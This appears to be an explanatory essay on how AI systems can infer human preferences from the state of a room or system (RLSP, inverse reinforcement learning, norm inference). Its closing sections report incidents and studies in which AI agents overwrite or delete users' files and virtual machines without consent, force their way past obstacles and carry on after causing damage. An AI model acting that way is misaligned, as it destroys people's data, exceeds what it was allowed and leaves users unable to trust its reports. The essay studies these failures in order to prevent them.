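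| What the two hunters choose | True rewards | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first alternative, each hunter is better off hunting the stag whatever the other does, so both hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium. In the second, it is also stable for one to hunt the stag while the other hunts hares, which isn't true in the real game. A robot that joined the hunt assuming either set of rewards could badly misjudge what would happen if someone changed plans.

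If the observer had seen both people hunt hares, it could not have told whether they would have preferred to hunt the stag together. This problem doesn't arise with one person. Many reward functions may fit her behaviour, but all her best policies are equally good for her, whereas one equilibrium of a game can be worse for everyone than another. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. However, an observer usually sees just one, and in general even one is impractically hard to compute.

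Their remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which assumes that people choose with some randomness, much as in the Boltzmann model. If each hunter sometimes makes the worse choice, the observer can learn from how often. In their example, one hunter goes after the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, and the observer knows how random each of them is. Let a be the advantage of hunting the stag when the other hunter does so, and b the advantage of hunting hares when the other hunter does that. The two hunters' frequencies give two equations:

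0.89a − 0.11b = 2.58

0.78a − 0.22b = 2.14

The solution is a ≈ 3 and b ≈ 1, which matches the true rewards and rules out both alternatives in the table. The observer also needs to know that the game is the same for both hunters. If they had been equally random, they would have hunted the stag equally often, leaving the observer with one equation for two unknowns.

Freihaut and Ramponi also value the method because it leaves only one equilibrium, so the observer need not wonder which of several it is looking at. (In the stag hunt, this depends on the hunters being random enough. With a tenth of the randomness in the example, there would be a second equilibrium in which both nearly always hunted hares.)

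Even so, the observer learns only differences between rewards, and these don't show which outcome is best for the hunters. Suppose each hunter gained an extra 10 whenever the *other* one hunted hares, perhaps because stag hunting tramples everyone's crops. Both hunting the stag would still be worth 3 each, but both hunting hares would be worth 11. The values of a and b would not change, because the extra 10 does not depend on a hunter's own choice. The hunters would therefore go on chasing the stag as before, although they would be much better off if both hunted hares.

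The same is true of any one-off decision. If other people's choices harm me equally whatever I do, the harm gives me no reason to act differently, so no record of my choices can reveal it. A student's decision to keep TikTok can show that having it is worth $55 more to her than being left out, but not how much she minds the others having it. Bursztyn and colleagues could measure that only because they offered each student a choice about everybody's accounts.

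In larger games, behaviour reveals even less about rewards. If two people each have ten possible actions, their behaviour consists of 18 independent numbers, while their rewards for every combination of actions make up 200. Freihaut and Ramponi explain that an observer can recover only the average reward a person gets from each action, given what the other usually does. The observer can recover more if one person's gain is always the other's loss and each person's action contributes separately to the reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also derives conditions for recovering rewards in games of pure conflict, though people who share a kitchen are rarely in that situation.

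*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that an observer can remove much of the ambiguity about someone's reward by watching them in two groups whose members affect the environment differently enough. If Alice moves in with somebody who likes 16 degrees and the thermostat settles at 17, her agreement with Carl on 21 starts to look like a compromise. But the paper finds that some ambiguity can remain if people care about each other. Alice might turn the heating up because she doesn't want Carl to be cold.

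An observer may also mistake an incentive for a preference. If the landlord refunds part of the heating bill whenever the flat stays below 20 degrees, both flatmates may keep it at 19 though neither likes it. An and Du (2026) point out in *DIML* that methods which infer a separate reward for each person do not distinguish what people want from what a system of payments makes worthwhile, and that different payment systems can lead to the same equilibrium. Their algorithm instead tries to reconstruct the payments from how people change their behaviour while they are still learning which choices earn them more. In simulations that included road tolls and subsidies for public goods, it reliably recovered the differences in payoff that could be identified from the data. A robot that enters the flat after the thermostat has settled at 19 has not seen the flatmates adjust to the refund, so it lacks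 the data this algorithm uses.

### What people with different goals have in common

When people who want different things all leave something alone, their agreement may be better evidence than one person's restraint. Shah and colleagues suggest, as future work, using this agreement to improve RLSP. The inferred reward would have one part for the tasks people pursue, such as getting to the black door, and another for things they want to keep as they are, such as unbroken vases. Since tasks vary more from person to person, a robot could tell the two parts apart and combine only the second with its instructions.

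In the vase calculation, with a 30% chance that Alice always walked round the vase from habit, the likelihood ratio was 2.6 after five trips. It would have fallen to 1.7 after 25 trips, because by then even a careful Alice would probably have broken the vase unless habit kept her away from it.

Suppose five flatmates make five trips each, and each separately has a 30% chance of the same habit. The robot compares the possibility that all five care about the vase with the possibility that none does. Each flatmate contributes a factor of about 2.64, so an intact vase gives a ratio of 2.64⁵ ≈ 128. The number of trips is still 25, but all five people are unlikely to have the habit. The robot's confidence rises from 63% to 99%.

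An intact vase is especially good evidence in a shared home because it stays intact only if everyone is careful. Ignoring habits, if four flatmates care and the fifth doesn't, the vase survives only about 1% of the time. For the same reason, a broken vase is poor evidence of what most of them want. The thermostat is different because anyone can undo the last person's choice, so its setting doesn't build up evidence about the whole household.

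Watching people with different goals can help reveal the rules they share. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that you expect a friend not to break your plates, whether they are making toast or washing up. Its algorithm is given each person's goal and looks for actions that would help achieve those goals but that nobody takes. If breaking plates would speed up several tasks and people never do it, it is probably against the rules.

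They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze to ten different goals. The robot could pass through walls but paid a penalty for doing so, and the algorithm had to infer where the walls were from routes that avoided them. Given routes to only one goal, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Given routes to all ten, it approximately recovered the maze. Learning from each goal separately and then combining the answers did not work. The algorithm had to find one set of walls that explained all the routes together.

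Kim and colleagues also prove when such data would determine a rule exactly. The observer would need as many sufficiently different experts as there are combinations of states and actions, and each expert would have to be able to get more reward by breaking the rule. They argue that a robot can behave safely without that many experts, which is far more than any household could supply. But the second requirement explains why the flatmates who are informative about the vase are those who would gain by taking the route that breaks it.

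The robot may not know what each person was trying to do. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, handle this case with an algorithm called CoCoRL. Their example is drivers who take different routes but follow the same rules of the road. CoCoRL allows a robot to do any mixture of behaviour it has already seen, which is safe if everyone it watched was safe. The robot must treat all other behaviour as possibly forbidden, and they prove that it can't safely allow more without further assumptions.

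The same paper proves that the proposal to split the inferred reward has a limit, because for some rules no single penalty added to everyone's reward can explain what everyone does. Suppose a block of flats allows one hour of music practice a day. A pianist values each hour at 2 units and a drummer values it at 5, and both practise for exactly an hour. A penalty of 2 per hour would explain why the pianist is content to stop, but the drummer would carry on all day. If the penalty were 5, the drummer would be content to stop, but the pianist would never start. A large enough penalty for broken vases can stop everybody from breaking them, so the proposal works better for flat prohibitions than for rules about how much of something people may do.

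### A shared rule or a shared obstacle

People with different goals may all avoid the same action because they cannot take it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulated two kinds of traveller crossing a small grid, one who likes grass and one who likes rocks. The algorithm received 20 routes with no labels showing which kind of traveller had taken each. It sorted the routes into two groups with different preferences, then looked for squares that both groups seemed to avoid. It correctly marked the water as forbidden.

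But the water in this simulation was impassable, so the routes contained no information about whether either traveller would have liked to enter it. The algorithm also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had entered them, although they were just out of the way.

In Alice's flat, a sofa might block the route past the vase. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sofa has been there all along, and otherwise the five flatmates have no habits that would protect the vase. If the sofa is there, it protects the vase from all five of them. The likelihood ratio for 25 trips is then 1.7 instead of 128, the same as if one person had made them all. Having more people strengthens the evidence only if their reasons for sparing the vase are independent.

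Agreement is therefore good evidence of a shared preference when each person could have acted differently, at least some of them would have gained from doing so, and no common cause stopped them all. The first condition is often easy to check. A robot can see whether a sofa is in the way, and should do so before concluding that everyone cares about the vase. Common causes that leave no trace, such as a landlord's threat to keep the deposit, are harder to rule out.

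Watching how people react to each other can also show whether they avoid an action because of a rule or because it is physically impossible. In *NormGym* (2026), a set of test environments, a newcomer has to work out one of 50 hidden norms from what others do while pursuing their own goals and from the public penalties for breaking it. A penalty is evidence that people can do something and that others object to it, since nobody needs to penalise an impossible action. A robot that sees only the state of a room will usually miss the penalties, unless someone has left a trace such as a written complaint.

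Even a correctly inferred rule may not be one that people want. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), simulated agents infer norms when others seem to act against their own interests. If several agents walk past ripe apples on someone else's land, a newcomer concludes that taking them is forbidden. Because it pools observations of agents with different desires, it needs far less experience than methods that learn from being punished. It then follows the norm, which gives the next newcomer more evidence. The norms survived even as new agents gradually replaced all the experienced ones.

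To keep the calculation manageable, each agent assumes that all the others already know the norms for certain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be false, since the others might also be guessing from what they see. The husbands in Riyadh were guessing in much the same way. They saw that other men's wives stayed at home, and most inferred that there was less support for women working than there was. A robot that pooled evidence from all their households would have inferred the norm correctly but been wrong about what most of the men thought of it.

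## What goes wrong when an AI system relies on the assumption, and what repairs it

Suppose an AI system had planned weekly schedules for the families in Riyadh and learned what they wanted from how they lived. It would have seen that few wives worked outside the home, inferred that the families preferred this, and filled the wives' weekdays with housework. Most of the husbands had no objection to women working, but the schedules would have made that harder to discover. An AI system that acts on a wrong inference about what people want can help preserve the conditions that it drew the inference from, and the next observer will then make the same mistake.

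### A desk that stays cluttered

A robot using RLSP tends to leave things as they are, even in a home with one occupant, because the reward it infers usually favours the room as Alice left it. Shah concludes in the dissertation that a robot will usually need other information about her preferences before it has reason to change anything.

In the gridworld tests, that information was the specified reward, which the robot multiplied by λ and added to the inferred one. But sometimes no single value of λ can settle every conflict between the two rewards. Suppose Alice asks the robot to clear her cluttered desk and to hurry. The specified reward is 1 for clearing the desk and 1 for taking a shortcut that would break the vase. From the state of the room, the robot has inferred a reward of −3 for breaking the vase. It has also inferred a reward of −4 for clearing the desk, because Alice has left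 the desk alone for weeks. The robot will clear the desk only if λ is greater than 4, but it will take the shortcut and break the vase whenever λ is greater than 3.

An AI system should treat these two penalties differently. Alice had to take care not to break the vase each time she crossed the room, but she could leave the desk cluttered by doing nothing. Shah's claim that a state is most useful for learning what not to do makes sense for damage that people had to avoid. If the claim covered everything people haven't done, clearing the desk would count as damage too. The best repair is to let Alice's instructions override any supposed preference that she could have satisfied by doing nothing.

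A room's owner would soon notice if a robot refused to clear her desk, but she would take longer to notice the improvements it never suggested. Developers could test whether the robot misses such improvements by putting it in rooms whose owners have already said what they dislike about them.

### Oxygen and other things out of reach

The inferred reward can also give too little weight to things people need but did not produce, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah makes a similar point about quasars, which nobody could change even if they wanted to. The air suits people very well because evolution adapted them to it. An observer who noticed people adding carbon dioxide to the air might even infer that they want more carbon dioxide in it.

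This error would not show up in a household test, since a household robot can't use up the oxygen in the atmosphere. It would matter for a system that could change things people never could. Shah and colleagues think it may become important as AI systems grow more capable.

To repair this, the robot can check whether the state of the room would have been less probable if Alice had felt differently, rather than treat a weight of zero as permission. If the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for every preference it considers, the room gives it almost no evidence of what she wants, and it should leave the object alone or ask her. If she had many chances to protect something and repeatedly let it break, the robot has some reason to think she doesn't mind.

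### Dust, batteries and moving boxes

Sometimes the robot infers a wish from something that nobody intended. Suppose dust settles on any vase within a week, and Alice has ten dusty vases. The robot doesn't know that dust settles on its own, so it assumes a vase has a 90% chance of being dusty if Alice wants it dusty and a 10% chance otherwise. Each vase then gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of her wanting dusty vases, and all ten together give a ratio of about 3.5 billion. The robot would try to stop Alice from dusting, and she would then discover the error.

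A robot that doesn't know how its environment changes on its own can learn some of this by observation, for example by watching dust gather in an empty room. Shah is not very worried about robots lacking this knowledge, because these dynamics are facts about the world that a powerful AI system should learn anyway. A robot without it could still look for regularities, such as many whole vases and no broken ones. But most cliffs have no warning signs, and a robot that protected every regularity might stop people from putting signs up.

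The used-up battery is harder to interpret, because the robot can understand how batteries work and still not know why Alice used one. She may have wanted the train to run, or she may have wanted fewer batteries. Putting the last battery in the train when it runs low is good under either explanation. Throwing the battery away is good only if she wanted fewer batteries, so a robot that considers both explanations has a reason to ask first. A robot that has settled on a single set of weights, including some dislike of batteries, has no such reason. Finding another room with a stopped train and a drawer full of batteries would help the robot tell the two explanations apart.

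Alice may also have intended the state the robot finds, but only as a step towards something else. Shah imagines a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house and infers that she likes having boxes in her living room. RLSP makes this mistake because it models Alice's activity as ending when the robot arrives.

Suppose packing takes 5 units of effort and moving tomorrow is worth 20. If the robot's model includes tomorrow, packing is worth 15 to Alice, and she will almost certainly do it whether or not she likes boxes. If the model ends today, packing is worth −5, and she would do it only 0.7% of the time if she were indifferent to boxes. When she does pack, the only other explanation available to the robot is that she likes boxes. It might then pack things she meant to leave out, or object when the movers carry the boxes away.

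According to Shah, there was no good reason to end the model there. The researchers took the assumption from a method for learning from demonstrations, where it makes more sense, and noticed the problem when the work was nearly done. A better model would have Alice keep acting after the robot arrives. The method Chandra and colleagues used for the half-spelled word already allows for an interrupted plan.

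### Whose wishes the state reflects

In a shared home, the state mostly reflects the wishes of whoever has the most power to change it. Suppose Alice prefers 18 degrees, Carl prefers 24, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. If they compromise on 21 degrees, their total discomfort is 9 + 9 = 18. At 22 degrees, where they settle if Carl has twice as much influence, the total is 16 + 4 = 20. If a landlord locks the thermostat at 18, the total is 36, all of it Carl's. A robot that learned only from the thermostat would maintain whichever of these settings it found, regardless of the discomfort.

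With a locked thermostat, the failure would show only in Carl's complaints. The robot has to ask the people who can't change the setting, as well as those who can. It also needs a rule for how much each person's comfort should count, which is a moral question that can't be settled with thermostat readings.

Once robots and AI agents also change the environment, its state partly reflects what they did. Suppose Alice's robot puts her mug on the low shelf by mistake. She drinks from it every day, and every evening the robot returns it from the sink to where it was that morning. If the robot has no record of who put the mug there and treats five such mornings as Alice's own choices, it will calculate a likelihood ratio of about 25 in favour of the low shelf, the same as in the earlier mug example. The correct ratio is close to 1, because the only evidence of her preference is that she didn't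 object.

Alice may also get used to the low shelf. RLSP assumes that preferences are fixed, which Shah lists as one of its limits. Stuart Armstrong argues that preferences can change and be manipulated. A record of who moved what would stop the robot from treating its own mistakes as evidence of what Alice wants, but it could not show which shelf she would prefer if the robot had never interfered.

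### Separating the background from the task

If the robot could split the inferred reward as Shah and colleagues propose, it would combine only the background conditions, such as not breaking vases, with Alice's instructions:

final reward = inferred background conditions + λ × specified reward

One person may be enough to identify these conditions if her goals change over time. If Alice goes to the black door on some days and the purple door on others, but avoids breaking the vase each time, her care for the vase is a background condition, unlike her interest in either door.

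The split would also stop a robot from picking apples unasked. The gridworld tests counted that behaviour as a success, but Shah and colleagues doubt that it is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. The split would not fix the cluttered desk, because Alice leaves the desk alone whichever door she is heading for, so the clutter would look like another background condition.

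An AI system can also treat its instructions as evidence of what people want. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that a designer wrote a reward that works well in the environments she had in mind. If Alice was picturing an empty hall when she told the robot to hurry, the fact that she didn't mention vases isn't evidence that she doesn't care about them.

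When a reader proposed combining inverse reward design with RLSP, Shah agreed that the two should fit together. A robot could use inverse reward design during training to get a range of plausible reward functions, then use that range as its prior when it studies the home where it will work. Shah thought it might even be safe to maximise the resulting reward directly, without the extra caution that inverse reward design normally needs. The combination was hard to test, though, because nobody had been living in the simulated environments that researchers used for inverse reward design, so their states contained no evidence about anyone's preferences.

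### When it is worth asking

A robot that asked Alice about every conflict between her instructions and the inferred reward would be useless, but it can work out when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose breaking the vase costs 3 units if Alice cares about it and nothing if she doesn't. A detour costs 2 units and a question costs 0.2, and she always answers truthfully. The table gives the expected cost of each option:

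| Confidence that she cares | Take the shortcut | Take the detour | Ask first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.88 | 2 | 2.12 | Detour |
| 54% | 1.62 | 2 | 1.28 | Ask |
| 5% | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | Shortcut |

The middle row uses the 54% confidence from the case where the robot didn't know whether Alice had ever gone near the vase. A robot that replaced this uncertainty with an average penalty of 1.62 would take the shortcut. A robot has to track its uncertainty to work out that asking is better, and the basic version of RLSP does not track it.

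The calculation is reliable only if the robot's confidence is accurate. If its model of Alice is wrong, the robot may be 96% sure when it should be 54% sure, and so it won't ask her.

### The state as a starting point in an assistance game

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) describes an approach in which a machine has no fixed, known objective and keeps learning about people's preferences while it works. In one mathematical version, the *assistance game*, the robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. According to CHAI, machines designed this way behave cautiously, defer to people and allow themselves to be switched off.

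In such a game, the robot has a reason to learn from the room without being told to, because the room contains evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise. Shah proposes using this evidence to form the robot's initial beliefs, which it then updates as it interacts with Alice.

Alice's instructions now change what the robot believes she wants, whereas the additive rule only weighs them against that belief. After watching her garage stay full for ten weekends, the observer was 96% confident that she liked it that way. Suppose the robot starts with that confidence, Alice asks it to clear the garage, and somebody who wanted it cleared would be 50 times as likely to ask as somebody who liked it full. The robot's confidence that she likes it full then falls to about 30%, so her one request rightly outweighs ten weekends of inaction.

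But an assistance game still needs a model of how people behave, and a bad model can make the robot's initial beliefs too strong to correct. After finding nine of Alice's ten vases broken, a robot that misjudged how careless she was put the odds that she didn't care about them at 30,000 to 1. If she asks it to be careful with the last one, and this request is 50 times as likely from somebody who cares, the odds are still 600 to 1 that she doesn't, so the robot would ignore her. To prevent this, it should allow for its model being wrong. We saw that a 30% chance of habit kept the likelihood ratio for an intact vase below 3.3, and a similar allowance for carelessness would limit how much a robot could conclude from broken ones.

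### Why Shah would not maximise the inferred reward

Shah has said that the inferred preferences should not become a utility function for an AI system to maximise. One argument is that a system can't do better than the people it learns from unless it has a good model of their mistakes. Without one, it will mostly try to leave things as they are. RLSP was meant only to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about people's preferences without asking them for more feedback. Shah hoped it could help AI systems acquire common sense and follow human norms.

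In an online discussion soon after the paper came out, a reader questioned its comparison of RLSP with penalties on impact, because the reader thought those penalties were mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, which RLSP doesn't attempt. Shah agreed that RLSP could not simply replace them and said that preventing a catastrophe would depend on the rest of the AI system. If pressed, Shah would say that a system that followed human norms wouldn't do anything too extreme. But RLSP solved none of the theoretical problems with norm-following AI, and Shah had no account of how it would lead to safe AI.

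The reader also asked how RLSP would compare with ordinary IRL on a huge scale, for example with devices that recorded many people for months or years. Shah expected IRL to do much better with that much data, and thought RLSP was more fragile because slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions could cause large errors in the inferred reward. The reader replied that having RLSP consider a longer past might be cheaper than recording people for longer. Shah doubted that this would close the gap. Shah thought the results would be bad with either method, but that a system maximising RLSP's reward might do less damage because that reward favours leaving things alone.

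The theorems support Shah's claim about the amount of evidence, since a room can't reveal more about Alice's preferences than a full record of her behaviour. The gridworld tests partly support the claim about fragility. RLSP still performed well when its estimate of how long Alice had been acting was wrong, but the tests did not include an incorrect model of the dynamics. RLSP's main advantage is that the robot can learn from the room as it finds it, without anyone having to wear a recording device.

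### Penalties on impact

An impact penalty works without an explanation of why the room is the way it is, so it would protect the oxygen as well as the far-away vase. But it also discourages changes that people want.

Adjusting the size of the penalty may not solve this. According to Shah, such a penalty should prevent catastrophes, still allow the AI system to do what people want, and work without knowledge of their values. Shah worries that a small penalty will fail to prevent catastrophes, a large one will block useful work, and one in between may do both. Inferring preferences from the state drops the requirement to work without knowledge of people's values, which lets the robot tell some welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

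The penalties also depend on the optimisation assumption more than they appear to. Shah and colleagues argue that doing nothing is an attractive standard of comparison because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary action is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Doing nothing is a bad standard when the world is not how people want it, as in a flat with a burst pipe.

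The two methods fail in different situations, so it makes sense to use both. A robot could rely on the inferred reward where Alice had real opportunities to act, and on a penalty for irreversible changes where the room contains no evidence. It would then avoid breaking the far-away vase and still replace the battery.

### AI agents that overwrite and delete

AI agents that work on people's computers now face a version of the vase problem. A user asks an agent to fix a program or free up some space without saying which files to leave alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack the system, and the rest describe weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm.

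In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, the most common problem was overwriting files (44%), followed by deleting them (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was clear. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered it.

One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. People rarely publish a report when an agent behaves well, so we can't tell from these reports how often such accidents happen.

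Harmless wording can lead an agent to cause damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that phrases such as "save it" or "continue in the same file" could lead agents to overwrite an original when they should have made a copy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, found harmful side effects from two highly capable models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the models got stuck, they tended to force their way through instead of asking for help. In about a third of the 216 attempts, they bypassed the interface that a user would see.

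OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models, which write software, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. Such edits are unusually good evidence of what the user wants, because the user has just taken the trouble to make them. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding the model for not reverting them. It also instructed the model to discuss conflicts with the user before continuing.

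This training did not solve the problem for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to finish a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as GPT-5.5 overall but slightly worse at avoiding overwrites. In separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one simulated session, a user allowed it to delete three specific virtual machines. It could not find them, so it started deleting three others, and later admitted that unsaved work might have been lost.

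*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that the same model deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. A low failure rate can still cause real losses when many people use a model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

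### Would reading the existing state have helped?

In some of these cases, the agent could have avoided the mistake by checking first. For example, it could have checked a virtual machine for unsaved work before deleting it. But the agent that misread "~" already knew which file it was supposed to delete, and needed to know what its command would do.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that shows an agent which files each command has changed and lets it undo the changes. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents kept the changes because they appeared to fit the user's goal, but YoloFS still held them back until the user had reviewed them. YoloFS also keeps a journal of what the agent changed. A similar record would stop Alice's robot from mistaking its own mug placements for hers.

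Showing an AI system the whole state does not prevent unwanted changes either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models carried out 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Every model received a full description of the initial state and an instruction to ask if a request was ambiguous. They still made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. When the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the description of the one to forward, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. The rate for the other tasks was 8.4%.

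These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed as traps, and the 11 models did not include the newest ones. The researchers also counted any change beyond the request as unauthorised, even one that a thoughtful assistant might have made. But when three people reviewed a sample of the changes, they reached a majority verdict on 78, and it matched the benchmark's on 72 of those. So the strict definition probably explains only a small part of the result.

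An agent may also find something important and not use it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In one set of tasks, the agents saw documentation for a command that would return the solution. They saw it in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some of them may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating, so this is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears. Engländer concludes that agents use the environment to fetch information they expect, and seldom change their plans when they find something unexpected. An agent that treats a folder this way could see a user's only copy of a document listed there and still delete it.

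Prompting an agent to investigate what the user needs has helped a little. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent estimate how far a question fell short of what the user wanted to know, then look up hidden information before answering. If a user asked where a colleague was, for instance, the agent might also check whether she was busy. This raised the agent's coverage of unstated needs by 0.07 compared with an agent that did not make the estimate. However, the estimates were poorly calibrated, so they helped the agent decide to look but not judge how much looking would help. The method added nothing when the agent already had the relevant information.

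None of these evaluations tested a system that infers preferences from a state as RLSP does. The inference is also probably weaker for files than for vases. Alice had to walk round her vase, but an old file survives on a disk without anyone taking care of it. Its survival, like that of the vase in the back room, is weak evidence that she wants it. Recent edits, careful folder names and notes in the margins are better evidence, because they take effort to produce.

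An agent doesn't need strong evidence to leave a file alone. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that an old file matters, but deleting it would do 100 units of harm if it does, and would free space worth 1 unit. The expected harm is 5 units, so the agent should keep the file or ask, even though it is 95% sure that nobody would miss it. If the agent knows that a program can recreate the file in seconds, as with many temporary files, it can delete the file without asking. For this decision, knowing whether the loss is permanent matters more than having a good estimate of what the owner wants.

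In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, confirming changes with the user cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Frequent questions also wear people out. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval of the agent's actions had contributed to the problem. They argue that some users turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. YoloFS reduces the number of questions by letting the agent make changes that the user can later undo and asking in advance only about sensitive files.

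Some tests count asking for confirmation as a failure. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines a widely used benchmark in which a scripted user never answers the agent's proposals, so a model that asks before deleting something fails that turn. In the benchmark's basic category, 322 of the 734 reference answers take a destructive action without confirmation. When unrequested destructive actions were counted against the models, the leading model's score fell by 14.5 percentage points. Adding notes about what each function does made no measurable difference for any of the eight models tested.

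Reminders can work in other settings. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents in time-travel stories where reading a record of an event could make the event impossible to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of episodes. A reminder in the rules that reading can remove options roughly halved that rate, and putting the same reminder beside every record cut it to 1%. The stories are artificial, but checking something can also change it in ordinary life. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the sample. An agent that checks the state before acting therefore needs to consider what the check will change.
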